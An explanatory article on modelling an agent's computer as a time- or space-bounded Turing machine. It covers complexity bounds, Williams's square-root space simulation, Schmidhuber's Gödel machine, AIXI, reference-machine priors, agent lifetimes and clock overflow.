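# Time-bounded and space-bounded Turing machines as models of an agent's computer

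## Turing machines, resource limits and agents with a single life

A Turing machine is an abstract computer with a finite table of rules, a finite set of internal states and one or more tapes divided into cells. At each step it reads the cell under its head, looks up the rule for that symbol and its current state, writes a symbol, moves the head by at most one cell and enters its next state. Alan Turing introduced the machine in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) to show that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is provable. The Turing machine is now a standard definition of what a computer can do.

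Researchers who study learning agents in the abstract also use Turing machines. To prove things about an agent that plans, learns or rewrites its own program, they need an exact description of the agent's computer, including how much memory it has, what it does in one step and how many steps it will ever execute. Turing's original machine has unlimited tape and no time limit. A space-bounded Turing machine may use only a limited number of tape cells, and a time-bounded one must finish within a limited number of steps. Using such machines to model an agent's computer is a topic in agent foundations, the theory of idealised decision-makers.

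### A machine with three rules

A binary counter, one of the programs in the University of Cambridge's *Turing Machine Example Programs*, adds one to the binary number on its tape. The work happens in a single state, which one can call "carry", and the head starts on the last digit. The state has three rules:

- If the cell holds 1, write 0, move one cell to the left and stay in "carry".
- If the cell holds 0, write 1 and halt.
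- If the cell is blank, write 1 and halt.

The full program has two more states, which only move the head to the last digit and return it there afterwards. The machine runs as follows when started on 1011, which is eleven in binary. The cell under the head is in bold.

| Steps executed | Tape | State |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101**1** | carry |
| 1 | 10**1**0 | carry |
| 2 | 1**0**00 | carry |
| 3 | 1**1**00 | halted |

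The result, 1100, is twelve in binary. Each row of the table shows a configuration, which consists of the tape contents, the head's position and the internal state. Turing called this a "complete configuration". It determines everything the machine will do next, so two runs that reach the same configuration continue identically from there, even if their earlier steps differed.

Turing then showed that one machine can simulate any other. A rule table is a finite text, so it can be written on a tape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a universal machine that keeps another machine's rules in one region of its tape and that machine's successive configurations in a second. It finds the rule that matches the state and scanned symbol in the latest configuration, writes out the next configuration and repeats. This takes extra time, since the universal machine must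 travel up and down its tape for every step it imitates. But because programs are stored as symbols on the tape, a program that can read and write those symbols can inspect a copy of itself or overwrite its own code, an ability that every self-modifying agent depends on.

The counter halts on every number. Other machines run forever, and no machine can distinguish the two kinds in all cases. If one could, an engineer could use it to build a second machine, D, which takes the description of any machine and halts exactly when that machine would *not* halt on its own description. When given its own description, D would halt if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction.

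The contradiction depends on unlimited time. Anyone can find out whether a machine halts within a thousand steps by running it for a thousand steps. The answer to a bounded question like this can always be computed, though doing so may take many steps, which an agent must take from its own supply.

### Limits on steps and limits on cells

Turing's definition counts a function as computable if some machine computes it, however much tape and time that machine needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the definition leaves these resources unlimited so that no function counts as uncomputable merely for lack of memory or time. This makes results about what computers cannot do very strong. Showing that a function is computable is a rather weak result, because computing it may need more memory than anyone could build out of all the atoms in the universe.

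A limit on steps or tape can make the counter give a wrong answer. When it starts on 111, it changes the three digits to zeros, moves to the blank cell on their left and writes a 1 there, which gives 1000 after four steps in four cells. If the machine may execute only three steps, it stops with 000 on the tape. If it has only three cells, it also ends with 000, because it has nowhere to write the 1. The wrong answer is the same in both cases, but the first machine can be fixed only by allowing more steps and the second only by adding tape.

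The two limits are also not on a par. A head that moves at most one cell per step cannot visit more than a thousand new cells in a thousand steps, so a limit on steps brings a limit on cells with it. The reverse fails: a machine can use the same few cells again and again, and it can loop forever in a small space. (It must then repeat itself, because a fixed number of cells allows only finitely many configurations.)

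Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, normally states both limits as functions of the input's length. *Complexity Theory*, a set of course notes from Loyola Marymount University, defines time as the largest number of steps a machine takes on any input of size *n*, and space as the largest number of cells it uses beyond those of the input. Slides from Boston University (2026) count all the tape cells, including the input's. The counter's worst case is a row of *n* ones, which takes *n* + 1 steps and, counting all the cells, *n* + 1 cells. A problem is feasible, in the sense set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, if a machine can solve it in a number of steps proportional to a polynomial in the input's length, such as *n*² or *n*³.

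A sorting program gets a new allowance of steps for each list, and the allowance is larger for longer lists. But an agent that lives for a fixed number of steps has to use them for everything it will ever do, and it gets no more when a problem is harder.

### The agent's cycle and its single life

An agent repeatedly receives an input, computes, acts on its environment and collects a reward. The environment changes between inputs, partly because of the agent's actions. A textbook Turing machine, by contrast, starts with everything it needs on the tape and produces a result. Some theorists think this mismatch is serious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Goldin proposed "persistent" Turing machines in 2000 to capture interactive processes, and that Martin and colleagues argued in 2023 that ordinary Turing machines give no satisfactory mechanistic account of interactive computation.

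The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, deals with the matter by letting the environment into the step itself. If *s*(*t*) is the state of the hardware at time *t* and *Env*(*t*) the state of the environment, then

*s*(*t*) = *F*(*s*(*t* − 1), *Env*(*t* − 1)),

where *F* is a fixed transition function. On a Turing machine *s*(*t*) encodes the configuration and *F* the rule table. Part of *s* holds the latest input, another part holds the output that may affect the environment, and the reward arrives as a further input. New input comes in only after the program has executed an instruction that requests it.

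In version 5 of the paper, from December 2006, the hardware may be "a universal or space-bounded Turing machine" or the abstract model of a personal computer. It "has a single life which consists of discrete cycles or time steps", numbered *t* = 1, 2 and so on, and its total lifetime *T* "may or may not be known in advance".

Schmidhuber uses "cycle" to mean one elementary operation of the hardware, so a single decision may take millions of cycles, all of which count toward *T*. In other models, including Hutter's (below), a cycle is a whole round of perceiving and acting, and computation within the round carries no penalty unless the theorist adds one.

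An agent with a single life cannot reset, as many learning methods do after trying and scoring each program. As Schmidhuber points out, the full value of a way of behaving depends on all the reward it collects until the end of the agent's life, so a naive test of one program would take the entire life, leaving no time to use the result. To compare two ways of behaving, the agent therefore has to predict the value of at least one of them.

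### Why the computer has to be part of the model

When each step of computation takes time, two programs that always choose the same actions may not be equally good, and the computer they run on matters. For many purposes, a theorist can ignore these differences by treating computation as instantaneous. One of Schmidhuber's examples where time matters is an agent whose task is to prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Its reward is 1/*t*, where *t* is the time it takes to produce and verify the first such proof, so halving *t* doubles the reward.

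But running time depends on the machine as well as the program. Adding tapes to a Turing machine does not change what it can compute, but it can greatly change the number of steps. According to the Boston University slides, a one-tape machine that simulates a multi-tape machine may need, for each simulated step, a number of steps proportional to the length of the whole original run. A proof that takes a million steps on several tapes could then take about a trillion on one, and the reward would shrink about a millionfold. That is a worst case, and the slides describe the slowdown between reasonable machines as "only" polynomial. A polynomial slowdown matters little for classifying problems, but it can prevent an agent with a fixed *T* from completing the proof.

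Self-modification is a second reason to specify the machine. An agent considering a change to its own program has to work out what the changed program would do, which depends on how the hardware executes each instruction. It also has to weigh the steps needed to find and install the change against the steps it hopes to save, and it cannot count either without a defined machine.

### Two designs, and the language of proofs

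The Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's design for an agent that does this reckoning by formal proof, is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose self-referential formulas inspired it. Its initial program has two parts, a solver and a proof searcher. The solver acts on the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for a change to the program, called a rewrite, and a proof that making the change now yields more utility than leaving the program as it is. Schmidhuber calls the statement to be proved the target theorem. Utility is whatever formal quantity the designer wants to maximise, typically the expected sum of rewards from now until *T*. Once the searcher has proved the target theorem, and if enough time remains to make the switch at the moment the proof specifies, the machine executes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the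 proof searcher.

The other design is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent. It weighs a class of possible environments (in the most ambitious case, every computable one) and picks the action with the highest predicted reward. This generally requires unlimited computation for each input. Hutter's AIXI(t,l) is the version for a finite computer, restricted to programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps per action.

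Both the Gödel machine and AIXI(t,l) search for formal proofs. A formal proof is a sequence of statements, each of which either is an axiom, which the system accepts without argument, or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule of inference. For the counter, one axiom is that whenever the machine is in "carry" and the scanned cell holds 1, that cell holds 0 one step later. Another is that the machine starts in "carry" and scans the fourth cell, which holds 1. It follows that the fourth cell holds 0 after one step. A program can check such a proof line by line, but finding one may take longer than the agent has.

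Claims about how fast these searches run usually use O() notation. A running time *f*(*n*) is O(*g*(*n*)) if there is some constant *c* such that *f*(*n*) is at most *c* times *g*(*n*) for all sufficiently large *n*. The Gödel machine's hardware keeps the current time *t* as a binary number and adds one to it in every cycle, just as the counter does. Schmidhuber states that this takes at most O(log *t*) steps and on average O(1), a constant. The number *t* has about log₂ *t* binary digits, and in the worst case the carry runs through all of them. But half of all binary numbers end in 0 and take one step, a quarter take two, an eighth take three, and so on, so the average is about two.

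A method has optimal order, or is O()-optimal, if it is as fast as the best possible method up to a constant factor, which can be arbitrarily large. Schmidhuber's example is Universal Search, Leonid Levin's general method for finding programs that solve a problem. It is O()-optimal for a broad class of problems, but Schmidhuber writes that its constant slowdowns are typically far greater than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A computer that executes a billion steps a second for a hundred years completes only about 3 × 10¹⁸ steps, so a guarantee with such a constant is true but useless to an agent running on it. Much of the argument over bounded machine models concerns what theorists can offer instead.

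### The modelling task

The theorist needs to describe an agent's computer precisely enough to prove things about the agent, without assuming resources it could never have. The theorist first chooses a machine and the size of its memory, because the other choices have no meaning until a step is defined. Next, the theorist sets the agent's lifetime, known or unknown, and specifies what the agent should value within it. If the agent is to reason about its own program, these choices must then be stated as axioms it can use.

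The steps must then be divided between searching for a better program and acting, because a step spent on one is usually not available for the other. This division determines how long the agent can search, and so which improvements it can hope to prove before *T*. One difficulty is that the improved program may itself act on proofs. Another is that the proof may not arrive in time, in which case the agent must either test the change in a way that takes fewer steps or do without it. Finally, a fair judgment of the finished program compares it with the other programs that the same machine could have run.

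## Choosing the machine and the size of its memory

Schmidhuber leaves the choice of hardware for a Gödel machine open. His 2006 text allows a universal Turing machine, a space-bounded Turing machine or an abstract model of a personal computer. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) adds an artificial recurrent neural network. A Gödel machine can in principle run on any of the four, since the design needs only a state and a fixed rule for updating it, but the choice affects how much the agent can store and how many steps a task takes.

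### Four candidates

A universal Turing machine with unlimited tape is the easiest to reason about because its rule table can be short and it never runs out of room. Its universality matters most to a self-improving agent, because the agent can install any program its proof searcher finds on the hardware it already has.

A space-bounded Turing machine follows the same kind of rules on a limited number of cells, so the theorist can ask whether the agent's plans fit into its memory. Until a Gödel machine rewrites itself, it has to store its current program, its axioms, the candidate replacement and the unfinished proof at the same time. These always fit on an unlimited tape but may not fit on a limited one. Schmidhuber concedes that a realistic Gödel machine cannot benefit from improvements whose usefulness it cannot prove within its time and space limits.

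A microprocessor with limited storage is the model closest to the computers people own. Its state consists of the storage contents, the register values and the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction. The processor can reach any storage address in about one step, whereas the head of a Turing machine must move there cell by cell. Step counts on this model are therefore a fair guide to running time on a real chip. However, the hardware takes longer to describe, because a processor has many kinds of instruction and a Turing machine has only one.

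In a recurrent neural network, each unit computes its activation from the activations that other units had one step earlier. Schmidhuber writes that such a network can in principle match the power of any traditional computer, and that the agent's initial program may then be a pattern of activations instead of a string of symbols. But to match a universal machine, the network needs unlimited storage, for example in activations of unlimited precision. A network with fixed connections and 1,000 units that store 32 bits each has only as much changing state as a tape of 32,000 binary cells.

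### Universality on a finite tape

No machine with a finite tape is strictly universal, because some programs need more cells than it has, but it can still run any program that fits. Suppose a universal machine has a million cells, sets aside 10,000 of them for another machine's rule table and needs three cells to encode each cell of that machine's tape. It can then imitate any machine whose table fits in that space and which uses up to 330,000 cells, as long as it overwrites each old configuration instead of keeping them all. A machine can avoid the threefold encoding by replacing its old program directly with the new one, but the new program must still fit.

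For an agent with a known lifetime of *T* steps, a long enough finite tape works as well as an unlimited one, because the head can never run off a tape with *T* cells on either side of its starting point. The century-long life of 3 × 10¹⁸ steps in the previous section would require about 375,000 terabytes in each direction if the cells are binary. An ordinary computer has far less memory, so it may run out long before the agent's lifetime ends. If *T* is unknown, no finite tape is certain to be long enough.

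### What a fixed memory can do

A machine with a fixed number of cells is a finite automaton, meaning a machine with finitely many configurations. They are easy to count. If the machine has *q* internal states and *n* binary cells, then there are *q* possibilities for the state, *n* for the position of the head and 2ⁿ for the contents of the tape, which makes

*q* · *n* · 2ⁿ

configurations in all. With 10 states and 20 cells the number is 10 × 20 × 1,048,576 = 209,715,200.

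If this machine receives no input, and nothing outside it alters the tape, it must halt or repeat itself within 209,715,200 steps. After that many steps it would have gone through 209,715,201 configurations, counting the one it started in. Only 209,715,200 different ones exist, so at least one must have occurred twice. The configuration determines everything that follows, and the machine therefore goes round the same loop forever. Anyone who runs the machine for that long and counts the steps can tell whether it halts. (The count takes 28 bits, so the machine could not keep it on its own 20 cells.)

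At a billion steps per second, the test takes about a fifth of a second. But every extra cell more than doubles the number of configurations. With 100 cells and the same 10 states there are about 1.3 × 10³³, and running through them all would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years, roughly three million times the age of the universe. The life of an agent with even a few hundred bytes of memory will end long before the number of configurations guarantees a repeat.

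The argument changes when the machine receives input, because its next configuration then depends on what the environment sends as well as on its current configuration. A machine that returns to an earlier configuration can therefore behave differently the second time. The argument can still apply to the machine and its environment together. If the environment is deterministic and has *k* possible states, the pair must repeat a joint state within *k* × 209,715,200 steps. There is no such bound if the environment is random or has infinitely many states.

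The number of configurations still limits how much the agent can remember. There are 2²⁸ = 268,435,456 different sequences of 28 input bits, which is more than the machine has configurations. At least two of these sequences must therefore leave the machine in the same configuration, and it will respond identically after either one. If the right action depends on which of the two it received, no program for this machine can get both cases right.

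### A memory that grows with the input

No fixed tape is long enough for the binary counter to handle every number. To treat the counter as a method for numbers of every length, a theorist gives it a space bound that grows with the input length *n*, here *s*(*n*) = *n* + 1. For any one *n*, the machine still has finitely many configurations and the argument about loops still holds, but no fixed limit on the number of configurations works for every *n*.

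For an agent, it is less clear what *n* should be, because input keeps arriving. If *n* is the length of all the input so far, the bound *s*(*n*) = *n* gives the agent one memory cell for every bit it has received, so its memory keeps growing. If *n* is the length of only the latest input, the memory has to shrink whenever a short input follows a long one, and the agent loses what it had stored in the removed cells.

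A fixed number of cells is the better model of one particular computer. A bound that grows with the size of the input is better for studying how much memory a kind of task needs as it gets larger. Most theorems about time and space concern growing bounds and ignore constant factors, so they give only a rough indication of the time or memory needed at any particular size.

### How the two limits constrain each other

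A machine that runs for *t* steps touches at most O(*t*) cells. Conversely, the configuration count implies that a machine that halts while using *s* binary cells does so within *q* · *s* · 2ˢ steps. These bounds allow running time to range from proportional to memory up to exponential in it.

The hierarchy theorems show that enough extra time or space always makes some new problem solvable. Richard Stearns, Juris Hartmanis and Philip Lewis proved the space version in 1965. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Ryan Williams, 2025) uses a form that applies to two bounds, *s*(*n*) and *s*′(*n*), that are both at least *n* and that a machine can compute within the space they allow. If *s*(*n*) eventually exceeds every constant multiple of *s*′(*n*), then some problem is solvable in O(*s*(*n*)) cells but not in O(*s*′(*n*)).

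The proof adapts the machine D from the halting argument. The new D takes a machine's description, simulates the machine on that description within *s*(*n*) cells and gives the opposite answer. D also counts the steps and can stop once the count exceeds the number of possible configurations, because the simulated machine must then be in a loop. So for every machine that uses at most *s*′(*n*) cells, D gives a different answer on at least one input.

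The time hierarchy theorem, a textbook result, has the same form but needs a slightly wider gap. On multitape machines, the larger number of steps must outgrow *t*′(*n*) log *t*′(*n*), where *t*′(*n*) is the smaller number. The extra logarithm comes from simulating machines with any number of tapes on a machine with a fixed number.

These theorems show that no fixed amount of memory is enough for every computation, but not how much memory a computation of a given length needs. In 1968 John Hopcroft and Jeffrey Ullman proved that O(√*t*) cells are enough for any *t*-step computation on a machine with one tape. For the more powerful multitape machines, Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant proved a bound of O(*t*/log *t*) in 1977. Nobody improved on it for almost fifty years, until Williams proved that O(√(*t* log *t*)) cells are enough. He writes that theorists seem to have believed for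 decades that such a saving was impossible.

For a computation of 10¹² steps, the three bounds give these numbers of cells if one ignores the constant factors and takes logarithms to base 2:

| Method | Cells | For *t* = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every cell the run has visited | *t* | 10¹² |
| Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant | *t*/log *t* | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Williams | √(*t* log *t*) | 6.3 × 10⁶ |

In binary cells, that is a reduction from 125 gigabytes to less than one megabyte.

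Williams's theorem also implies that some problems solvable in *n* cells take nearly *n*² steps. Suppose that every problem solvable in *n* cells were solvable in *n*^1.9 steps. His simulation would then solve each of them in about *n*^0.95 cells, times the square root of a logarithm. This is less than *n*, and the space hierarchy theorem rules it out. The same argument works for any exponent below 2. An agent with a large memory and a short lifetime may therefore not have time to solve every problem that fits in its memory.

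### How the simulation saves memory

Williams cuts the run into time blocks of *b* steps and each tape into tape blocks of *b* cells. A standard modification keeps each head inside a single tape block during each time block. It slows the machine by only a constant factor and adds one tape. What happens in a time block then depends only on the machine's state at the end of the previous one and the latest contents of the tape blocks under the heads. Those contents come from earlier time blocks, which depend on still earlier ones.

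The dependencies form a tree when drawn out in full, with the last time block at the root and pieces of the input or of blank tape at the leaves. No branch is longer than about *t*/*b*. An early time block can appear in the tree many times, and the simulation recomputes it each time instead of storing the result.

The tree evaluation problem is to find the value at the root of such a tree. The obvious method works up from the leaves and stores intermediate results at every level. With *t*/*b* levels and about *b* cells per level, it needs about *t* cells, so it saves no memory. Williams instead uses a method that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024, which reuses the same cells at every level, even while they hold data that another part of the computation still needs.

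In a small arithmetic example, two registers hold 5 and 7, and the computation must not lose these numbers. One subroutine can add 2 to the first register or subtract it again, and another can do the same with 3 and the second register. The task is to add 2 × 3 to a third register. At each of the four stages below, the program multiplies the contents of the first two registers and either adds the product to the third register or subtracts it.

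| First register | Second register | Change to the third |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | +35 |
| 5 + 2 | 7 | −49 |
| 5 + 2 | 7 + 3 | +70 |
| 5 | 7 + 3 | −50 |

The third register has gained 6, which is 2 × 3. Subtracting 3 from the second register restores the original 5 and 7. The old contents cancel out, so the program works whatever they are and doesn't have to move them elsewhere. However, it runs each subroutine twice, while a program with spare registers would run each one once. If the subroutines work the same way, the extra calls multiply with each level.

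Cook and Mertz extend the idea from products to any function. They write the function as a polynomial and repeat the calculation, multiplying the old contents by a different constant each time. They choose the constants so that the old contents cancel in the sum. The number of repetitions at each node grows with *b*.

The shape of the tree depends on where the heads go, which nobody knows before running the machine. The simulation therefore tries every possible record of the heads' movements between blocks. For each head and each time block, the record contains only whether the head moves one tape block left, one right or not at all, so the whole record takes O(*t*/*b*) bits. Every node checks its part of the record against what the machine does there. If they disagree, the node outputs a failure value, which travels up to the root, and the simulation tries the next record.

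In total this takes O(*b* + (*t*/*b*) log *b*) cells. The first term is for the shared registers and the second is for tracking the current position in the tree. For *t* = 10¹², again ignoring constants, blocks of 100,000 steps would need about 166 million cells for the second term, while blocks of a billion steps would need a billion for the first. Blocks of about 6.3 million steps keep both terms to a few million cells.

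### What the saving costs in steps

The recomputation greatly increases the number of steps. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors* (Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan, 2026) gives the running time of Williams's simulation as 2^O(√(*t* log *t*)). At a billion steps per second, a computation of 10¹² steps takes 17 minutes. If the hidden constant is 1, simulating it takes 2^6,300,000 steps, a number with about 1.9 million digits.

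An agent with a single life cannot make that trade, because every step counts against *T*. The theorem covers which computations fit in a given memory when time does not matter, so it is no reason to build an agent with a megabyte of memory when its program needs 125 gigabytes.

Later work has not removed this drawback. In *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling*, Asadi and Cleve (2026) evaluate trees in nearly logarithmic space and in time polynomial in the length of the tree's full description. That description includes a table of values for every node, and for Williams's trees its length is already exponential in the block size. Henzinger and colleagues lower the running time to 2^O(√*t*) and the ordinary memory to O(√*t*) cells by borrowing memory that already holds other data, which they restore at the end. But for large *t*, their bound on the borrowed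 memory far exceeds the O(*t*) cells that the original run could have touched.

Other researchers have tried to lower the memory bound or extend it to other machines. Shalunov (2025), in *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation*, used a more direct argument to show that one can evaluate a circuit of *s* logic gates in O(√(*s* log *s*)) space. Nye (2025), in *TIME[t] ⊆ SPACE[O(√t)] via Tree Height Compression*, claimed a bound of O(√*t*) for multitape machines. According to *Improve TIME[t] ⊆ SPACE[sqrt(t log t)]*, an entry in an online list of open problems, Nye withdrew the preprint in January 2026 after acknowledging an error, and Williams's bound was still the record in August 2026.

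Williams could not extend his simulation to machines that jump to arbitrary addresses, as a microprocessor does, unless the addresses are easy to compute in advance. A block of *b* steps on a tape can affect only the cells near the heads, but on a processor it can affect *b* addresses anywhere in memory. Henzinger and colleagues report a manuscript from OpenAI with a simulation of *t* steps of a random-access machine in roughly *t*^(4/5) space. If the result holds up, it is the first saving for such machines beyond logarithmic factors.

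When an agent makes random choices, a simulation that recomputes a block must use the same coin tosses every time, and storing them all would take one cell per toss. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)*, avoids storing them by counting the accepting sequences of tosses, and shows that O(*t*/√(log *t*)) cells are enough, or about 1.6 × 10¹¹ for 10¹² steps. The result is provisional because the proof relies on an Anthropic preprint that has not been peer reviewed and that Ben Daniel checked only in part.

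### Moving a program to another machine

Williams notes that the choice of model hardly affects memory requirements. Essentially every kind of computer can solve the same problems in O(*s*(*n*)) space, as long as one counts every bit of storage. A theorist can therefore specify the agent's memory in bits without choosing between tapes and registers.

Step counts depend on the model much more than memory use does. A two-tape machine can imitate *t* steps of a machine with any number of tapes in O(*t* log *t*) steps, which turns 10¹² steps into about 4 × 10¹³. A multitape machine can imitate *t* steps of a random-access machine in O(*t*²) steps. Ignoring constants, a program that takes 10¹² steps on a random-access machine could therefore take up to 10²⁴ on a multitape machine. At a billion steps per second, that is the difference between 17 minutes and about 32 million years. If the agent's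 lifetime is meant to represent real time on a real computer, the random-access machine is the safer choice.

Dewey (2014), in *Additively efficient universal computers*, argues that such slowdowns can be avoided. He calls a computer *u* additively efficient if, for every other computer *i*, there are a program *p* and a constant *c* such that, for every input *x*, *u* run on *p* followed by *x* gives the same result as *i* run on *x* and uses at most *c* more of the resource in question. The slowdown is then at most *c*, however long the run.

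Dewey's argument goes back to the physicist David Deutsch. A sufficiently flexible machine could build another computer and give it the input, instead of imitating that computer step by step. Dewey proves that two conditions are enough. A whole process must use no more of the measured resource than the sum of what its parts use, and the machine must be able to build any other computer using an amount that does not depend on the input waiting to be processed. Time and memory plausibly satisfy both conditions. Memory multiplied by the time it is in use does not, because a longer input takes up more memory while the computer is being built.

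Dewey demonstrates the idea on a Turing machine with 28 states and five symbols. A short program on its tape writes out any other program, erases itself and leaves the head at the start of the new program, which then runs as if it had been there from the start. All the "computers" in this example are programs for one machine, so the result does not reduce a tape machine's slowdown relative to a processor. But it describes exactly what a Gödel machine does when it rewrites itself. An agent that overwrites its old program spends time on the writing only once, whereas interpreting the new program through the old one adds time to every step.

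For real hardware, Dewey argues only that a future civilisation could plausibly build a suitable machine, and he says that no present-day computer is flexible enough. Even if one were, *c* might be as large as the time it takes to build a factory. An agent benefits only if *c* is small compared with the rest of its life.

### The machine as a measure of simplicity

AIXI and other agents based on Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction also need a Turing machine to define their prior. They treat each possible environment as a program and give a program of *l* bits the prior weight 2⁻ˡ, so that simpler explanations count for more. The length of a program depends on the machine that reads it. This machine is called the reference machine, and it need not be the hardware the agent runs on.

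Zimmermann and Cremers point out in *Machine Spaces* that, on finite data, the choice of reference machine can bring the probability of any program that fits the data arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. Suppose that program P has 10 bits, program Q has 20, and only these two fit everything the agent has observed. P then gets 1,024 times the weight of Q, or 99.9 per cent of the probability. Now take a new reference machine that runs Q when its input begins with 1. When the input begins with 0, it runs the rest of the input as the old machine would. On the new machine, Q has one bit and P has 11, so Q gets 1,024 times the weight of P, and the probability of P drops to 0.1 per cent even though the agent's observations are the same.

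The standard reply is that the lengths of programs on any two universal machines differ by at most a constant, which enough data will outweigh. In the example, the agent can rule out P or Q once they predict different observations, since one of them will then be wrong. But the agent may have to act before that happens, and with a single life it may be unable to repair the mistake. Dewey's additive efficiency doesn't solve this problem, because a constant is enough to reverse the agent's conclusion.

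Zimmermann and Cremers would like a standard reference machine. They propose measuring the distance between two machines by how much one slows down when it simulates the other, then choosing the machine at the centre of the smallest ball that contains all real computers of the day. They list this among their open problems, and the centre would move whenever engineers built a new kind of computer. A theorist could instead use the agent's own hardware as the reference machine, but then two agents with different processors could draw opposite conclusions from the same short history.

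## Setting the lifetime and what the agent values within it

Once the theorist has chosen a machine, a step has a definite meaning, and the agent's life is some number *T* of these steps. The agent also needs a goal that covers all of them. Schmidhuber uses a "value to go", the expected sum of all rewards from the current cycle to the last:

*u*(*s*, *Env*) = *E*μ [ *r*(*time*) + *r*(*time* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env* ]

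The symbols have these meanings:

- *s* and *Env* are again the states of the hardware and the environment, here in the current cycle. The vertical bar means "given".
- *time* is the number of the current cycle, which the machine stores as part of *s*.
- *r*(τ) is the reward that arrives in cycle τ. It can be any real number, including a negative one.
- *T* is the last cycle of the agent's life.
- μ is the probability distribution that governs how the environment reacts. The agent may not know μ, but it has a set *M* of distributions to which μ belongs.
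- *E*μ is the expected value, an average over all possible futures weighted by their probabilities under μ.

Suppose *T* is 10 and an agent can collect a reward of 1 in every cycle by pressing a lever. It can also use one cycle to work out a better method, without any reward, and then collect 3 in every remaining cycle. In cycle 8 it has three cycles left, so the lever yields 3 and the better method yields 0 + 3 + 3 = 6. In cycle 10 the lever yields 1 and working out the better method yields 0, because no cycles remain in which to use it. The formula needs no separate penalty for computation, because the agent loses the reward it could have collected in the cycles it uses to compute.

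A designer can also choose a different goal, such as the worst-case reward or the reward per unit of time. *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (Schmidhuber, 2006) replaces *s* and *Env* with the history of the agent's inputs, outputs and rewards, and starts the sum at the next cycle. This variant is closer to what a real agent can calculate, because the agent may have a record of its history but cannot observe the full state of its environment.

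### A known lifetime

In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine receives a description of a large network of points, joined by edges of various lengths, and has to find a short closed path through all the points. The only reward arrives at *T* and equals 1 divided by the length of the shortest such path the machine has found, or 0 if it has found none.

A path of length 50 earns a reward of 0.02 and a path of length 40 earns 0.025, whether the machine finds it early or late, whereas in the Goldbach example every delay lowers the reward. The path-finding machine can therefore spend most of its lifetime improving its search method, provided that it leaves enough time to use the method, because a better path found one cycle after *T* earns nothing.

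The best action can depend on how much life remains. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that chooses once among three courses. Course A pays 2 per step after a wait of two steps, B pays 10 per step after five, and C pays 11 per step after six. The totals are:

| Steps left | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 16 | 50 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 1,996 | 9,950 | 10,934 |

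(The survey names B as the best course for 1,000 steps, but C earns more on these figures.) An agent with a known *T* should therefore take the best action for the number of steps that remain, rather than follow one fixed rule throughout its life. The best action may change as that number falls.

### Lifetimes that are unknown or that the agent can extend

If the agent does not know *T*, the expected value also averages over the possible values of *T*. Suppose that *T* is equally likely to be 100 or 1,000. At the start, a reward of 10 in cycle 500 adds only 5 to the expected value, because the agent has an even chance of not surviving to collect it. Once the agent has survived cycle 100, it knows that *T* is 1,000, and the same reward adds the full 10. The formula stays the same, but the designer has to supply probabilities for *T*.

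One reason *T* is often unknown, Hutter (2006) writes in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, is that how long people let a system run depends on how well it performs. In that case the agent's actions also affect *T*. Schmidhuber allows for this. In one of his examples, a robot needs at least one litre of petrol an hour and has to find hidden depots in partly unknown terrain. It dies when its tank is empty, when it falls off a cliff or when it reaches 100 years, and its reward is proportional to how long it lives.

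Suppose that the robot has five litres left, burns one an hour and earns 1 for each hour it lives. If it stays where it is, it lives for five hours. It could instead drive for two hours to a place that has a 20-litre depot with probability one half, with a 10 per cent risk of falling off a cliff just before it arrives. Its expected life is then

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 25) = 13.7 hours,

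so the trip is worth the risk. Thinking also uses petrol. If the robot spends more than three hours searching for a proof that it should go, it can no longer reach the depot.

The robot needs probabilities to calculate these sums, but it does not have them at first. Schmidhuber has it assume that its world follows the Speed Prior, a distribution that gives low probability to environments that are hard to compute. Under this assumption, near-optimal predictions are computable.

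### The size of the clock

A clock needs about log₂ *T* bits to give each of *T* cycles its own number. The century-long life in the earlier sections requires 62 bits, because it has 3.2 × 10¹⁸ cycles, which is between 2⁶¹ and 2⁶². At the same billion cycles per second, a 64-bit clock lasts about 584 years, while a 32-bit clock runs out after 4.3 seconds.

An ordinary binary counter returns to zero after its largest value, and this overflow can mislead the agent. Suppose, for example, that an agent has a lifetime of 600 years and a 64-bit clock that counts nanoseconds. After 590 years the clock reads about five and a half years, so the agent calculates that it has more than 594 years left when it has ten. It might then begin a project that it cannot finish.

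Overflow can also stop a Gödel machine from making a rewrite. The proof of a target theorem specifies a cycle *t*₁ for the switch, and the machine waits until *time* is greater than *t*₁ before it runs the new program. A 4-bit clock counts from 0 to 15. If *t*₁ is 15, the clock never shows a greater number, so the machine never runs the new program.

A third danger is that two different cycles have the same number after the overflow. The agent may have recorded that a memory cell held 1 in cycle 7, and may later record that it held 0 in cycle 7. These records contradict each other, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including the target theorem for a harmful rewrite.

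One extra bit doubles the clock's range, so a designer who knows *T* can easily avoid these failures. But no fixed memory is large enough for an endless life. Schmidhuber requires *time* to identify each cycle uniquely, and a machine can give distinct times to only as many cycles as it has configurations. Even if the 20-cell machine from the previous section used its whole memory as a clock, it would have to reuse a number after about a fifth of a second. Input from the environment doesn't help, because it leaves the number of configurations unchanged.

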